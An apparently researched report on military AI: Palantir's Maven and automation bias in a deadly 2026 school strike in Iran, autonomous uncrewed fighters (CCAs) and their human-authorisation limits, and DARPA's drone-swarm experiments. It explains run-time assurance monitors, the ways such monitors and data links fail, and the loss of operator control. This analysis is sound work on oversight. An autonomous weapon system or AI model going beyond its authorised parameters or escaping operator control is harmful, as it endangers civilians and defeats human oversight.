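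A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. People familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users often come to expect more from such a tool than the contract promises. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work said it has already caught some. The addition suggests that an automatic check for stale intelligence was feasible, though it is not an admission of fault.

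### Whether AI caused the error

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, drew on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. According to Military Times's summary, they blamed humans because people had maintained the stale data that Maven received. American forces have made comparable mistakes by themselves. In August 2021 they misidentified a target in Kabul and killed 10 civilians in a drone strike.

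This is a good argument against the claim that software mistook a school for a base, since no public evidence shows that it did and the false classification was years old. But it does not rebut the investigators' allegation that people checked less because they trusted the software to check. On the investigators' account, that reliance was one of the human errors, so human error and reliance on AI are compatible explanations.

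Stale data is the best-supported cause, since several news organisations reported it from their own sources. The part played by Maven rests on unnamed officials describing a report that nobody outside the government can read. It is also unclear whether "emerged" means that the software ranked the site highly or that people selected it from a list on a screen. On the public evidence, then, a causal link to an AI tool is plausible but unproven. Several kinds of record could settle the matter:

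- The history of the database entry would show who classified the site and when anyone last confirmed the classification.
- Maven's logs would show whether software or a person placed the school among the first day's targets.
- Copies of what reviewers saw would show whether the screen gave the age of the intelligence or implied that somebody had checked it.
- Usage records would show which images each reviewer opened, and for how long.

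Investigators could also give the same database to a second staff working without Maven. If that staff also chose the school, Maven would have contributed only speed. If they checked recent imagery and removed the school from the target list, the case that the original staff relied too heavily on Maven would be much stronger.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission) or to follow the machine's bad advice although better information is available (an error of commission).

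In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students track a target and watch a set of gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some students worked alone, while others had a computer aid that announced problems and recommended responses. The experimenters told the second group that the aid was very reliable but not perfect and that the gauges were always correct. When the aid failed to announce a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

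The account of CENTCOM staff waiting for Maven to flag stale intelligence describes an error of omission. If Palantir is right that Maven was not meant to do this, the case is worse than the laboratory one, because the students relied on a function their aid actually had. The comparison is limited, since the students were not trained officers and no lives depended on their simulator gauges.

Several people also review each target. If each of four reviewers misses 41 percent of such errors, as the aided students did, and their mistakes are independent, only about 3 percent of the errors will get past all four. But if each reviewer assumes that the software has already checked the age of the intelligence, they will tend to miss the same errors, and adding another reviewer will make little difference.

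In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), the same researchers reported that participants made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. If that holds for targeting staff, a review in which everyone knows who signed for what would prevent some mistakes and help explain others afterwards.

### Using the time that software saves

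CENTCOM has told its critics that faster tools leave people more time for difficult questions. Its spokesman, Timothy Hawkins, told Bloomberg that AI first screened incoming data so that specialists could concentrate on deeper analysis. According to the Russian news site Mail.ru, he described the tools as aids to experts in a process that complies with US policy, military doctrine and the law. He does not seem to have said how much of the saved time went to legal review or civilian-harm checks.

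The argument is sound in principle. A lawyer who no longer waits hours for a target file can spend that time reading it. Software can also check directly for danger to civilians, as Palantir's new function does by flagging old intelligence.

In this campaign, however, the Pentagon had cut the staff who would have used the time. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. These specialists map the civilians and civilian buildings around a target and propose less dangerous ways to attack it. Their review was not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. The officials who described the investigation to the Los Angeles Times could not say whether such a review would have saved the school. The school operated openly, though, so a map of nearby civilian buildings ought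 to include it.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from unchallenged assumptions. He argued that AI that copies existing procedures will make the same error faster, and that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that protect civilians. He also worried that forces might not study the results of their strikes, and without doing so they cannot know whether the tools are helping.

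There is little outside evidence. In *Maven's dawn*, written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, Shabibi (2026) analysed early American use of AI in Somalia. He found that civilian harm increased when the tools were introduced, and he saw no evidence that they had reduced it. This does not show that AI caused the increase, since other changes in the campaign could explain it, but it is evidence against assuming that better data processing protects civilians by itself.

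### Who has answered for it

By late November 2026 the Pentagon had not published its investigation into the school strike, which began in March. Officials had said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the elections. The Pentagon said the inquiry was continuing. A provision in the House defence bill would require the department to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. That would not guarantee publication, and the 30 days would not begin until the Pentagon declared the investigation finished.

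In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in another strike the same day. The mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the report is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* pointed out. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. A senior official told reporters that the United States "does not target civilians", but did not address the alleged failure to verify the target in that statement.

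No officer or official appears to have faced public discipline or prosecution, either for direct involvement in the strike or under the doctrine of command responsibility. The closest thing to political accountability was a resolution to impeach Hegseth, which the House of Representatives voted 211 to 204 to send to committee on 10 November. CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution* described the vote as effectively ending the attempt. The charges covered much more than Minab but included ignoring laws meant to limit civilian casualties. Hegseth called the effort a farce. Democrats could revive it in January, when they take control of Congress.

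### Delegation, limits, control and records

In Epic Fury, CENTCOM used software to sift intelligence and do much of the work of preparing target lists, but reserved the decision to strike for people. If the investigators' account is right, some staff also left it to the software to judge whether the intelligence was recent enough to use, though nobody had assigned it that decision. The administration chose the tempo and Hegseth cut the civilian-harm staff, so responsibility for the conditions under which targets were reviewed extends well above the people who reviewed them.

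The stated limits were US policy, military doctrine, the law and Cooper's promise that a human would decide. Officials have not described any rule requiring someone to check a site's classification against current imagery before it went on the target list. Such a rule would have been simple to write and would have applied to this school.

Any of the reviewers or the approving commander could have stopped the strike by removing the target before launch. They knew of no reason to object, and the only written warning, the analyst's remarks from 2019, was in a system that did not feed the target database.

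The record is probably far better than it is for most military mistakes. It includes the database entry, the analyst's remarks, interviews with the service members involved and, presumably, Maven's logs. The department whose conduct is in question holds all of it.

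## Uncrewed fighters that fly themselves: Collaborative Combat Aircraft

A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that the US Air Force plans to fly alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35. A person gives it a task, and software flies the aircraft and works out how to do the task. Its main mission at first will be air-to-air combat, where the Air Force wants more missiles and sensors in the air without risking more pilots. A CCA carries out the order itself, including launching a missile, whereas the tools in the Iran campaign produced target lists for people to act on.

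### Aircraft and software under separate contracts

In April 2024 the Air Force picked two designs for the first batch, which it calls Increment 1. General Atomics makes the YFQ-42A Vengeance, which first flew in August 2025 and can carry missiles in an internal bay. Anduril makes the YFQ-44A Fury, which first flew in October 2025 and carries them under its wings. The Fury grew out of a drone meant to play the enemy in pilot training, according to Rogoway's *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026).

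Anduril and General Atomics won production contracts on 17 June 2026, four months ahead of schedule. The contracts cover three production lots, and the first order had to wait for the fiscal 2027 budget, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026). Singsit reported in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (2026) that manufacturing has started anyway, partly with company money.

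The planned fleet has grown quickly. In June the Air Force promised at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. By September it wanted at least 500 by 2032, according to Trevithick's *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (2026), and its long-term goal is about 1,000. The exact price is secret, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* puts it below roughly $30 million, about a third of the price of an F-35. That is still far more than the Pentagon pays for the small drones it has tried to buy in quantity. For fiscal 2027 the service requested almost $1 billion to buy CCAs, $150 million towards the following year's purchases and $1.37 billion for development, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026).

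The autopilot comes with the airframe and keeps the aircraft stable and within its structural limits. The mission autonomy software turns a task into routes, formations and tactics. A human operator sets the task and authorises any shot.

The Air Force buys the mission autonomy software separately from the aircraft. Officials explained in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* that a government-owned standard defines how the software connects to the aircraft, so the same software can move from one type of aircraft to another. Six companies may supply the software, and three of them (Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace) are competing to be the main supplier for Increment 1. The Air Force plans to choose one by summer 2027 and will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets operators' needs. Brigadier General Timothy Helfrich, who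 runs the Air Force's fighter programmes, said in late September that the service was "getting close" to narrowing the field, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*.

Separate contracts let the Air Force replace poor software without buying new aircraft. They also make a failure harder to trace, because one company may have written the tactics and another the autopilot, while the government wrote the standard that connects them.

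### From task to launch

No public account follows a CCA through a complete engagement against a real aircraft. The tests of 2026 covered most of the steps separately, and together they suggest the following sequence:

1. Task: the operator gives an order, such as to patrol an area or attack a particular aircraft. In October an F-22 pilot sent a YFQ-44A broad instructions of this kind without flying it directly, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*.
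2. Manoeuvre: the mission autonomy software works out where the aircraft should go, and the autopilot takes it there. In tests that Stassis described in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (2026), Shield AI's software flew several CCAs in formation and used tactics for fighting beyond visual range.
3. Sensing: the aircraft needs a track, a running estimate of the target's position, course and speed. The track can come from its own sensors or, over a data link, from another aircraft or a radar on the ground.
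4. Proposed shot: the software calculates whether a missile could reach the target and tells the operator when it could.
5. Human authorisation: the operator orders the aircraft to engage.
6. Launch: the software prepares the missile, gives it the target's position and releases it. The AIM-120, the radar-guided missile in these tests, flies towards a predicted point, can receive corrections on the way, and switches on its own radar for the last stretch.

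The step in which the software proposes a shot is the least documented. In Anduril's account of its July test, the operator ordered the attack after the software received a track. The account does not describe the software suggesting the attack.

At these distances the operator cannot see the target, only a symbol on a display. Authorising the shot therefore means accepting the sensors and software's identification of the target. If they have labelled an airliner as a bomber, the operator may approve the attack in good faith, much as the reviewers in the Iran campaign accepted a false database entry.

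### The tests of 2026

The U.S. Air Force began with "captive carry" flights, in which the missile stays attached to the aircraft, and announced them in February in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses* (2026). Engineers used inert missiles to check the aircraft's strength, handling and compatibility with the weapon. Later tests checked that an operator's commands passed correctly over the data link to the aircraft and the missile.

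On 15 July the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert. Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president, told Breaking Defense (*In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone*, 2026) that the company's software received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired "as instructed". The Air Force called this a live-fire test, but its spokesperson said the missile was inert, Air Force Times reported. An inert missile normally has no explosive warhead.

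The YFQ-42A followed in November, firing the same type of missile from its internal bay, as Stassis reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (2026). Launching from a bay is harder in one respect, since the doors must open and the missile must fall clear of the aircraft. But a bay lets a stealthy aircraft carry missiles without becoming easier to see on radar.

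Both aircraft fired at a "digital target", an aircraft that exists only as data. Such a test can show that the operator's command reaches the aircraft, that the software carries it out, and that the missile separates safely and accepts the target's position. It can also provide measurements for checking the engineers' computer models. It is a sensible first step, and is safer and cheaper than destroying a target drone.

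A test against a digital target cannot show that the aircraft would find a real opponent, tell it from a friendly or civilian aircraft, or keep track of it through jamming. It also cannot show that the missile's radar would lock on, because nothing is in the sky to reflect the signal. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile was "tracking the target". He gave no details, and he most likely meant that the missile steered by the simulated data.

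Other countries had already gone further. In December 2025 a Turkish Kizilelma drone fired a missile at a physical target drone, and an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully engaged one with an AIM-120, according to *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026). Those tests are better evidence that the sensors and missile work together, but still weak evidence about target identification, because everyone involved knew which aircraft was the target.

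The Air Force has also begun to test how units would use CCAs. At Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, ground crews practised refuelling, reloading and relaunching the YFQ-44A while operational testers collected data (Military Embedded Systems, *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise*, 2026). In early December, two aircraft of each type flew about 1,785 miles from Creech to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters.

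Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, of the unit preparing CCAs for service, had said that the exercise would include the first live demonstration of a complete CCA attack sequence. Trevithick and Altman's *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (2026) quotes him on trust and on practical questions such as "Does the button I push to say ‘target’ work properly?" The Air Force had published no results when the aircraft arrived. It also has not said how often a command failed or a track was wrong in the earlier tests, so outsiders know that the launches worked but not how reliable the system is.

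### What the July announcement promised

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) contains two statements that seem to conflict. It states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release them "remains exclusively with a human operator". It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, as saying the tests showed that CCAs can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

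The statements are compatible if "employ" refers to the decision to fire and "sequence" to the actions that follow it. On this reading, a pilot selects one target aircraft and authorises an attack on it. The software then flies the uncrewed fighter to a launch position, prepares the missile and releases it at a suitable moment. Anduril's account of the July test fits, since an operator ordered the attack on a particular track.

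White's phrase also permits a broader arrangement. A pilot could mark out an area, describe a type of target and set a time limit, and the software would then fire at anything that matched. A human would still have made a decision, but only by setting a rule about targets, not by choosing each one. That would be hard to reconcile with an "exclusively" human decision to release each weapon. US policy might still allow it, because its standard of human judgment does not require a person to approve each shot. No published test shows the Air Force using CCAs in this way.

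Even on the narrow reading, the parameters matter considerably. Suppose a pilot authorises an attack on an aircraft 80 kilometres away and the software waits to fire until the range is 50 kilometres. If the two aircraft close at 600 metres per second, 50 seconds pass between the authorisation and the launch. A target flying at 300 metres per second covers 15 kilometres in that time. If the software loses the track for ten seconds, the target could be anywhere within 3 kilometres of where it was last seen. The software could then attach the track, and the authorisation to fire, to a second aircraft in that area.

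Somebody has to decide in advance what the software should do then. The parameters for a single shot might include:

- how long the authorisation lasts
- how long the track may disappear before the pilot must authorise the attack again
- how certain the identification must be, and which sensors may supply it
- how close friendly or civilian aircraft may be to the target or the missile's path
- whether the aircraft may fire a second missile if the first one misses.

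A pilot in a fight will not set all of these. The pilot may choose the target and the area, while mission planners load other limits before take-off and the software company supplies default values that nobody changes. "Pilot-defined" may describe only a few of the parameters that matter. In the example, an engineer who allowed a ten-second gap in the track would have helped decide which aircraft the missile hit, possibly years earlier and without knowing about the mission. The Air Force has not published a list of the parameters or said who sets each one.

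### Run-time assurance

Testers cannot try every situation that complex software might have to handle, so testing alone cannot show that an aircraft will always keep to its limits. Run-time assurance lets engineers use such software without first proving that it is always safe. A simple program, which engineers can test thoroughly, monitors the aircraft while the complex software flies it. When the aircraft nears a safety limit, the monitor takes over and carries out a simple recovery, such as levelling the wings and climbing, then returns control once the danger has passed.

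The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible. Suppose that an aircraft is descending at speed v, that the monitor takes time t to react, that the recovery produces a steady upward acceleration a, and that m is a safety margin. The monitor must take over at a height of at least

v × t + v² / (2a) + m

At a descent of 150 metres per second, with a half-second delay, an acceleration of 30 metres per second squared and a margin of 100 metres, that height is 75 + 375 + 100 = 550 metres. The monitor needs only the height, the rate of descent and a reliable estimate of how hard the aircraft can pull up, regardless of why the complex software has put it into a dive.

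The Air Force and DARPA faced this problem with the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 they modified so that experimental software could fly it. From December 2022 the X-62A flew with programs that had learned air combat through machine learning, and in September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Automatic safety limits restricted the software, and pilots on board could switch it off, though DARPA said the pilots never needed to during the dogfights. The X-62A has since intercepted a T-38 trainer that played the enemy, according to a War Zone report listed by Rogoway. A CCA has no pilot on board as the last safeguard, so its automatic protection has to be better.

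The crash of a YFQ-42A shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026 shows how such protection can fail. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Its president, David Alexander, told Trimble (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, 2026) that this was a new autopilot for hard manoeuvres with only about 43 flights, compared with almost 700,000 for the company's standard autopilot.

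Alexander explained that the new autopilot limits the commands it will carry out and adjusts those limits according to the aircraft's speed. This resembles run-time assurance, but the protection he described is part of the autopilot, not a separate monitor. Even a separate monitor could have allowed the same mistake if it had relied on the same wrong weight. A short test record also gives little reason for trust. Even if all 43 flights had gone perfectly, a failure rate of almost 7 percent per flight would still have been statistically plausible.

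General Atomics corrected the software and resumed flying on 21 May. The Air Force awarded the production contract less than four weeks later, and Helfrich said the crash had not affected the decision.

A similar monitor could enforce some limits on weapons. It could block a launch outside a permitted area, after an authorisation had expired, or too close to a friendly aircraft whose position was known. These checks only compare numbers. A simple program cannot establish whether the target is really an enemy when the sensors and the complex software have got it wrong. Run-time assurance can therefore make a CCA much safer to fly near, but it offers less protection to someone in an aircraft that the system has misidentified.

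### Losing the link

The Air Force has delegated the flying, much of the tactics and the mechanics of the launch to software. It leaves the decision to fire to an operator who, according to the July announcement, "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". The operator can do so only while the data link works, and the Air Force expects CCAs to fight in contested airspace, where an enemy will try to jam it. Officials do not appear to have said publicly what the aircraft will do if the link fails, and the consequences depend on when that happens.

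| When the link fails | What the operator can no longer do | The choice designers face |
|---|---|---|
| Before authorisation | Approve an attack | Continue the task without firing, wait or return to base |
| Between authorisation and launch | Cancel the attack | Let the authorisation lapse, or let the aircraft fire |
| After launch | Correct a mistake through the aircraft | Let the missile continue, or build in a way for it to abort |

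The safest rule is that an authorisation ends when the link is lost. The Defense Science Board took a similar view in 2016, when it made links optional for a team of supporting drones except where lethal force was a factor. But an enemy who learned of the rule could disarm the CCAs by jamming the link, which would give commanders a strong reason to let authorisations continue without it. The longer an authorisation continues, the more an attack depends on the parameters rather than the pilot.

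A working link doesn't guarantee control either. In the October test, the F-22 pilot directed only one CCA. A pilot directing several while flying a fighter will have less time to notice a bad track. Trevithick and Altman link to an Air Force general's warning that pilots risk "drowning in data".

The test flights have produced plenty of engineering data, but the Air Force has not described what an operational CCA will record. To reconstruct a mistaken shot, investigators would need the track and the sensor data behind it, the parameters in force and who set them, the times of the authorisation and the launch, the state of the link, and what the operator's display showed. They would also need to know which version of the software was running, because the Air Force intends to update it often and may buy it from several companies. The Air Force describes CCAs as "risk-tolerant", meaning commanders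 can send them where they might not send a pilot. A recorder on board could be lost with the aircraft, so the operator's side would have to keep at least part of the record.

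## One operator and hundreds of drones: DARPA's OFFSET experiments

A pilot directing two or three uncrewed fighters can choose a target for each, but nobody can do that for hundreds of drones. The operator has to give orders to whole groups and let software decide which drone does what.

How much the software has to do depends on the kind of swarm. Some swarms consist of a fairly small number of intelligent machines of different types that constantly exchange detailed messages. Others consist of hundreds or thousands of identical machines that follow simple rules and hardly communicate. The Defense Science Board considered the first kind harder to build, and found it remarkable that most Pentagon projects in 2016 were nevertheless of that kind. Supporters of military swarms often cited hive insects, which are an example of the second kind.

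Simple machines can be cheap enough to lose in large numbers, and they send no messages for an enemy to jam. The Board imagined small aircraft attacking a refuelling point with crude aim and relying on numbers to hit something important. Neither a person nor a program would choose what each aircraft hit, so the commander's choice of area would be the only real decision about targets.

The Board proposed its annual "swarm games" to explore ideas like this one. It is unclear whether the Army ever held them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) mentions a similar contest, in which two swarms of aircraft fought for control of the air. The contest built on research in which a team of two controlled fifty aircraft at once. Timothy Chung, who led that research, later managed OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a DARPA programme that ran from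 2017 to 2021 and tested larger swarms, mostly in mock towns.

### How swarms coordinate

The simplest way to coordinate a swarm is to give every machine the same rules for responding to its neighbours. In the "boids" model, which Craig Reynolds devised in 1987 to animate flocks of birds, each member keeps its distance from those nearby, matches their average speed and direction, and moves towards the middle of the group. No member needs a leader or information about the whole flock. The rules keep a group together and prevent collisions, but they do not divide up work, so ten drones that followed only these rules would all inspect the same roof.

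Auctions do divide up work. Software announces a task, every free drone replies with a bid, such as the number of minutes it would need to get there, and the lowest bid wins. Suppose that three drones have to inspect a depot, a church and a bridge, and that their bids in minutes are as follows:

| Drone | Depot | Church | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 4 |

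If the software offers the depot first, A wins it with a bid of four minutes. The church then goes to B, because A is busy, and the bridge goes to C. All three inspections begin within four minutes. If the software offers the church first, A wins that instead, C takes the depot, and B has to fly nine minutes to the bridge.

A lost message can also change the result. Suppose the depot comes first again, but a building blocks A's radio until the depot and the church are taken. C wins the depot, B wins the church, and A is left with a seven-minute flight to the bridge. In all three cases, every drone has followed its rules.

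The OFFSET team at the defence company Northrop Grumman, which included Taranta and colleagues, used this kind of bidding. Another company, Heron Systems, supplied an alternative in which the drones ran the auction among themselves. A drone that had lost contact with the operator's software could still accept a task passed on by another drone. This keeps a mission going, but it also means that a drone may accept work while the operator cannot reach it.

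Machines can also coordinate through marks in a shared environment, as ants do with scent trails, which biologists call stigmergy. A drone that has searched a street can mark it on a digital map so that the others go elsewhere. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a related method from one of the OFFSET field experiments. A user marked areas of interest on a tablet, and each drone steered so that the swarm's time in each area came to match the area's importance. If the user gave one block half the total weight and the swarm had spent only a third of its time there, the drones would steer towards that block. A drone out of contact with the others would carry on as though it were alone.

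### Testing the members and testing the group

A group of machines can fail even when each machine in it works correctly. One of the Defense Science Board's ideas was mobile mines that would stay still unless they came too close to one another, and would then move in some predetermined way. Suppose each mine is programmed to move ten metres north. A mine tested alone would stay still and pass. But two mines that drifted together would both move north, remain just as close, and move again until they had left the minefield. If each mine moved in a random direction instead, the two would probably separate, but one of them might then come too close to a third and trigger it.

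A designer could find that flaw on paper, but the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the size of the swarm. Ten machines form 45 pairs that might interfere with each other, and 250 form 31,125. Wind, obstacles, lost messages and enemy actions add further possibilities.

By 2017 the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons required testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". Ilachinski (2017) argued that existing test methods could not do this in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, a study for the research organisation CNA. He pointed to the number of states a system can be in and to surroundings that testers cannot fully specify. He also argued that a system that learns would need periodic retesting.

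Testers can still sample the possibilities by simulating a mission thousands of times with different weather and faults. If 3,000 independent runs produce no failure, the testers can be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below one in a thousand. But that figure applies only to the conditions they simulated, and only if the simulation is accurate.

The other main OFFSET team, led by Raytheon BBN, examined whether it could rely on simulation to study congestion in its swarm. The team had to launch many vehicles from a small area, where those with imprecise satellite positions could block each other. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) reports an analysis of the congestion before the final exercise and data on the number and length of real blockages during it. Further analyses afterwards used the mission plan to check whether the simulation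 was valid. This approach is sound for a known problem but less useful for problems that nobody has thought of measuring.

Engineers can also put a simple monitor on each drone, like the run-time assurance used for uncrewed fighters. The monitor can keep a drone inside a boundary or a minimum distance from its neighbours, but it cannot by itself enforce a limit on the group, such as no more than five drones above a street, because that requires each drone to know where the others are.

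More recent work adds a check of the plan before the swarm carries it out. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) combines a language model with temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about order and time, such as "never enter the no-fly zone" or "search the roof before entering the building". A program can reject any sequence of tasks that breaks such a statement. As in air planning, the language model may mistranslate the operator's wishes, so a person still has to check the translation.

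In an experiment, that checking put volunteers under stress. Their heart rate and skin conductance stayed fairly stable when the swarm could carry out its tasks with little help, but the signs of stress rose when a sequence failed and the volunteer had to go back to the language model.

### The OFFSET field experiments

DARPA wanted one person to direct up to 250 air and ground robots across about ten city blocks for up to three and a half hours. The Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman teams each built a complete system, and small companies and university groups added tactics and equipment. Both teams chose the harder kind of swarm, with several types of vehicle and heavy communication. Taranta and colleagues admit that their swarm was "more accurately a 'multi-robot system'", since researchers usually reserve "swarm robotics" for identical machines modelled on nature.

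The teams took their systems to a series of field experiments, mostly at military training sites with mock towns. Northrop Grumman's aims show how the programme grew:

| Date | Place | What Northrop Grumman's team tested |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | New York City (indoors) | Basic robot software |
| October 2018 | Camp Roberts, California | Controlling several machines through one interface |
| June 2019 | Fort Benning, Georgia | Simple scouting, with tablet and virtual-reality controls |
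| December 2019 | Camp Shelby, Mississippi | Networking a large swarm |
| June 2020 | Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington | Better tactics and an augmented-reality display |
| November 2021 | Fort Campbell, Tennessee | The full-scale swarm, with real and simulated vehicles together |

DARPA cancelled one further experiment because of COVID-19.

The mock town at Fort Campbell was about 300 metres across and had some 45 buildings. In the scenario, an enemy was developing a weaponised contagion there. The swarm had to scout the town, isolate the main targets, carry out a raid and seize important ground. Printed square codes, similar to QR codes, stood in for people, bombs and clues. Some had a Bluetooth transmitter that could "disable" any robot coming too close, and the robots used Bluetooth signals in place of weapons. From a distance a drone could read only an outer code, which gave little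 more than the label "person" or "object". It had to move closer to read an inner code, which showed whether the person or object was hostile, friendly or harmless.

Northrop Grumman brought 274 vehicles: 158 quadcopters, 97 ground rovers and 19 fixed-wing aircraft that could take off vertically. By the end of the two-week event, one operator was using 174 of them at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The system was supposed to support 250, but the team never reached that number in an official experiment, which it blamed on logistics.

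The operator drew orders on a map instead of steering vehicles. In one run, three fixed-wing aircraft scanned the town, quadcopters began closer scans of three areas a minute later, and ground vehicles set off for two zones a minute after that. The operator sent out the whole available force using only nine tactics, the team's term for its ready-made group manoeuvres. In a run with 100 vehicles, the swarm found about 600 of the printed codes in roughly the first 20 minutes.

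The raid went much less well. Northrop Grumman's ground vehicles could not locate themselves accurately enough to drive through doorways, so the company took part mainly in the scouting phase. The team showed that one operator can search a small town with 174 vehicles, but not that one operator can direct an assault with them.

Earlier in the programme, concrete buildings had created dead zones in the team's first Wi-Fi network. The team switched to a mesh network, in which the vehicles relay messages for one another, but then found that its standard messaging software could not handle more than a few tens of machines. Raytheon's vehicles used a mobile-phone network and lost their connection whenever they lost line of sight to the base station. The Defense Science Board had wanted constant jamming at its swarm games, but the Raytheon team assumed its commander would have reliable links to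 the battlefield.

"One operator" also refers only to the person at the controls. At Fort Campbell, Northrop Grumman's operator worked with a commander who made the plan, an engineer who dealt with faulty vehicles, a field operations officer, a network specialist, and eight or nine people who placed, recovered and repaired the machines. The team had 13 or 14 people, roughly one for every 13 vehicles. Taranta and colleagues expect better technology to reduce the need for field staff, but until it does, a swarm mostly moves people from the controls to other jobs instead of replacing them.

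### How hard the operator had to work

On the Raytheon team, a single "swarm commander" used virtual reality to direct the vehicles. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) measured the workload of two such commanders at Fort Campbell while each deployed more than 100 vehicles at a time.

The method relied mainly on wearable sensors that record signs of effort, such as variations in heart rate. Every five seconds, software used recent data to estimate the commander's mental, auditory and physical effort. It added estimates for speech and vision to produce one overall score. Earlier studies had set the thresholds at 60 for overload and 25 for underload, when a person has too little to do.

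Only 3.2 percent of 12,181 usable estimates showed overload. With one estimate every five seconds, that amounts to just over half an hour in about 17 hours of work. In Oregon State University's interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Julie Adams said that overload typically lasted three to five minutes and occurred in very stressful conditions, such as a day with 29 mph winds. The commanders told her they had never felt unable to continue. Their workload rose while they adapted a ready-made group order to the situation and fell sharply once they had sent it. Starting a plan prepared before the mission hardly changed their workload.

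Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!" That is fair for these two people, but both had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The software that estimated their workload was trained on a different task, supervising a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. It also modelled visual effort instead of measuring it, although watching a crowded display is a large part of the job.

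A low workload score does not prove that a commander is in control of the swarm, because someone who has stopped paying attention to half of it may also score low. To judge control, researchers would need to know how often the commander failed to notice a vehicle doing something wrong.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, though in a much simpler setting. They showed 34 people, recruited online, seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the effort involved. Adding or removing two or four drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but accuracy fell when eight or more were added and improved when eight or more were removed. Some people found a small reduction a relief, but people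 tended to rate the clip that followed it as at least as demanding as one with the same number of drones that followed no change.

Sudden changes of this size are realistic. At Fort Campbell the mock enemy quickly disabled many of Raytheon's vehicles, and staff revived the aircraft in batches after they flew back to the launch area. The results suggest that a commander may be least likely to notice a missing drone just after a batch returns. Hunt and colleagues caution that software can do most of this monitoring, and real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and handling unfamiliar problems, which the clips did not test.

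### Fan-out

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can manage the "fan-out". A simple formula estimates it:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to attend to it. If each robot can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to nine others in the meantime, for a total of 10. According to Taranta and colleagues, earlier experiments found that an operator could command between 8 and 12 robots.

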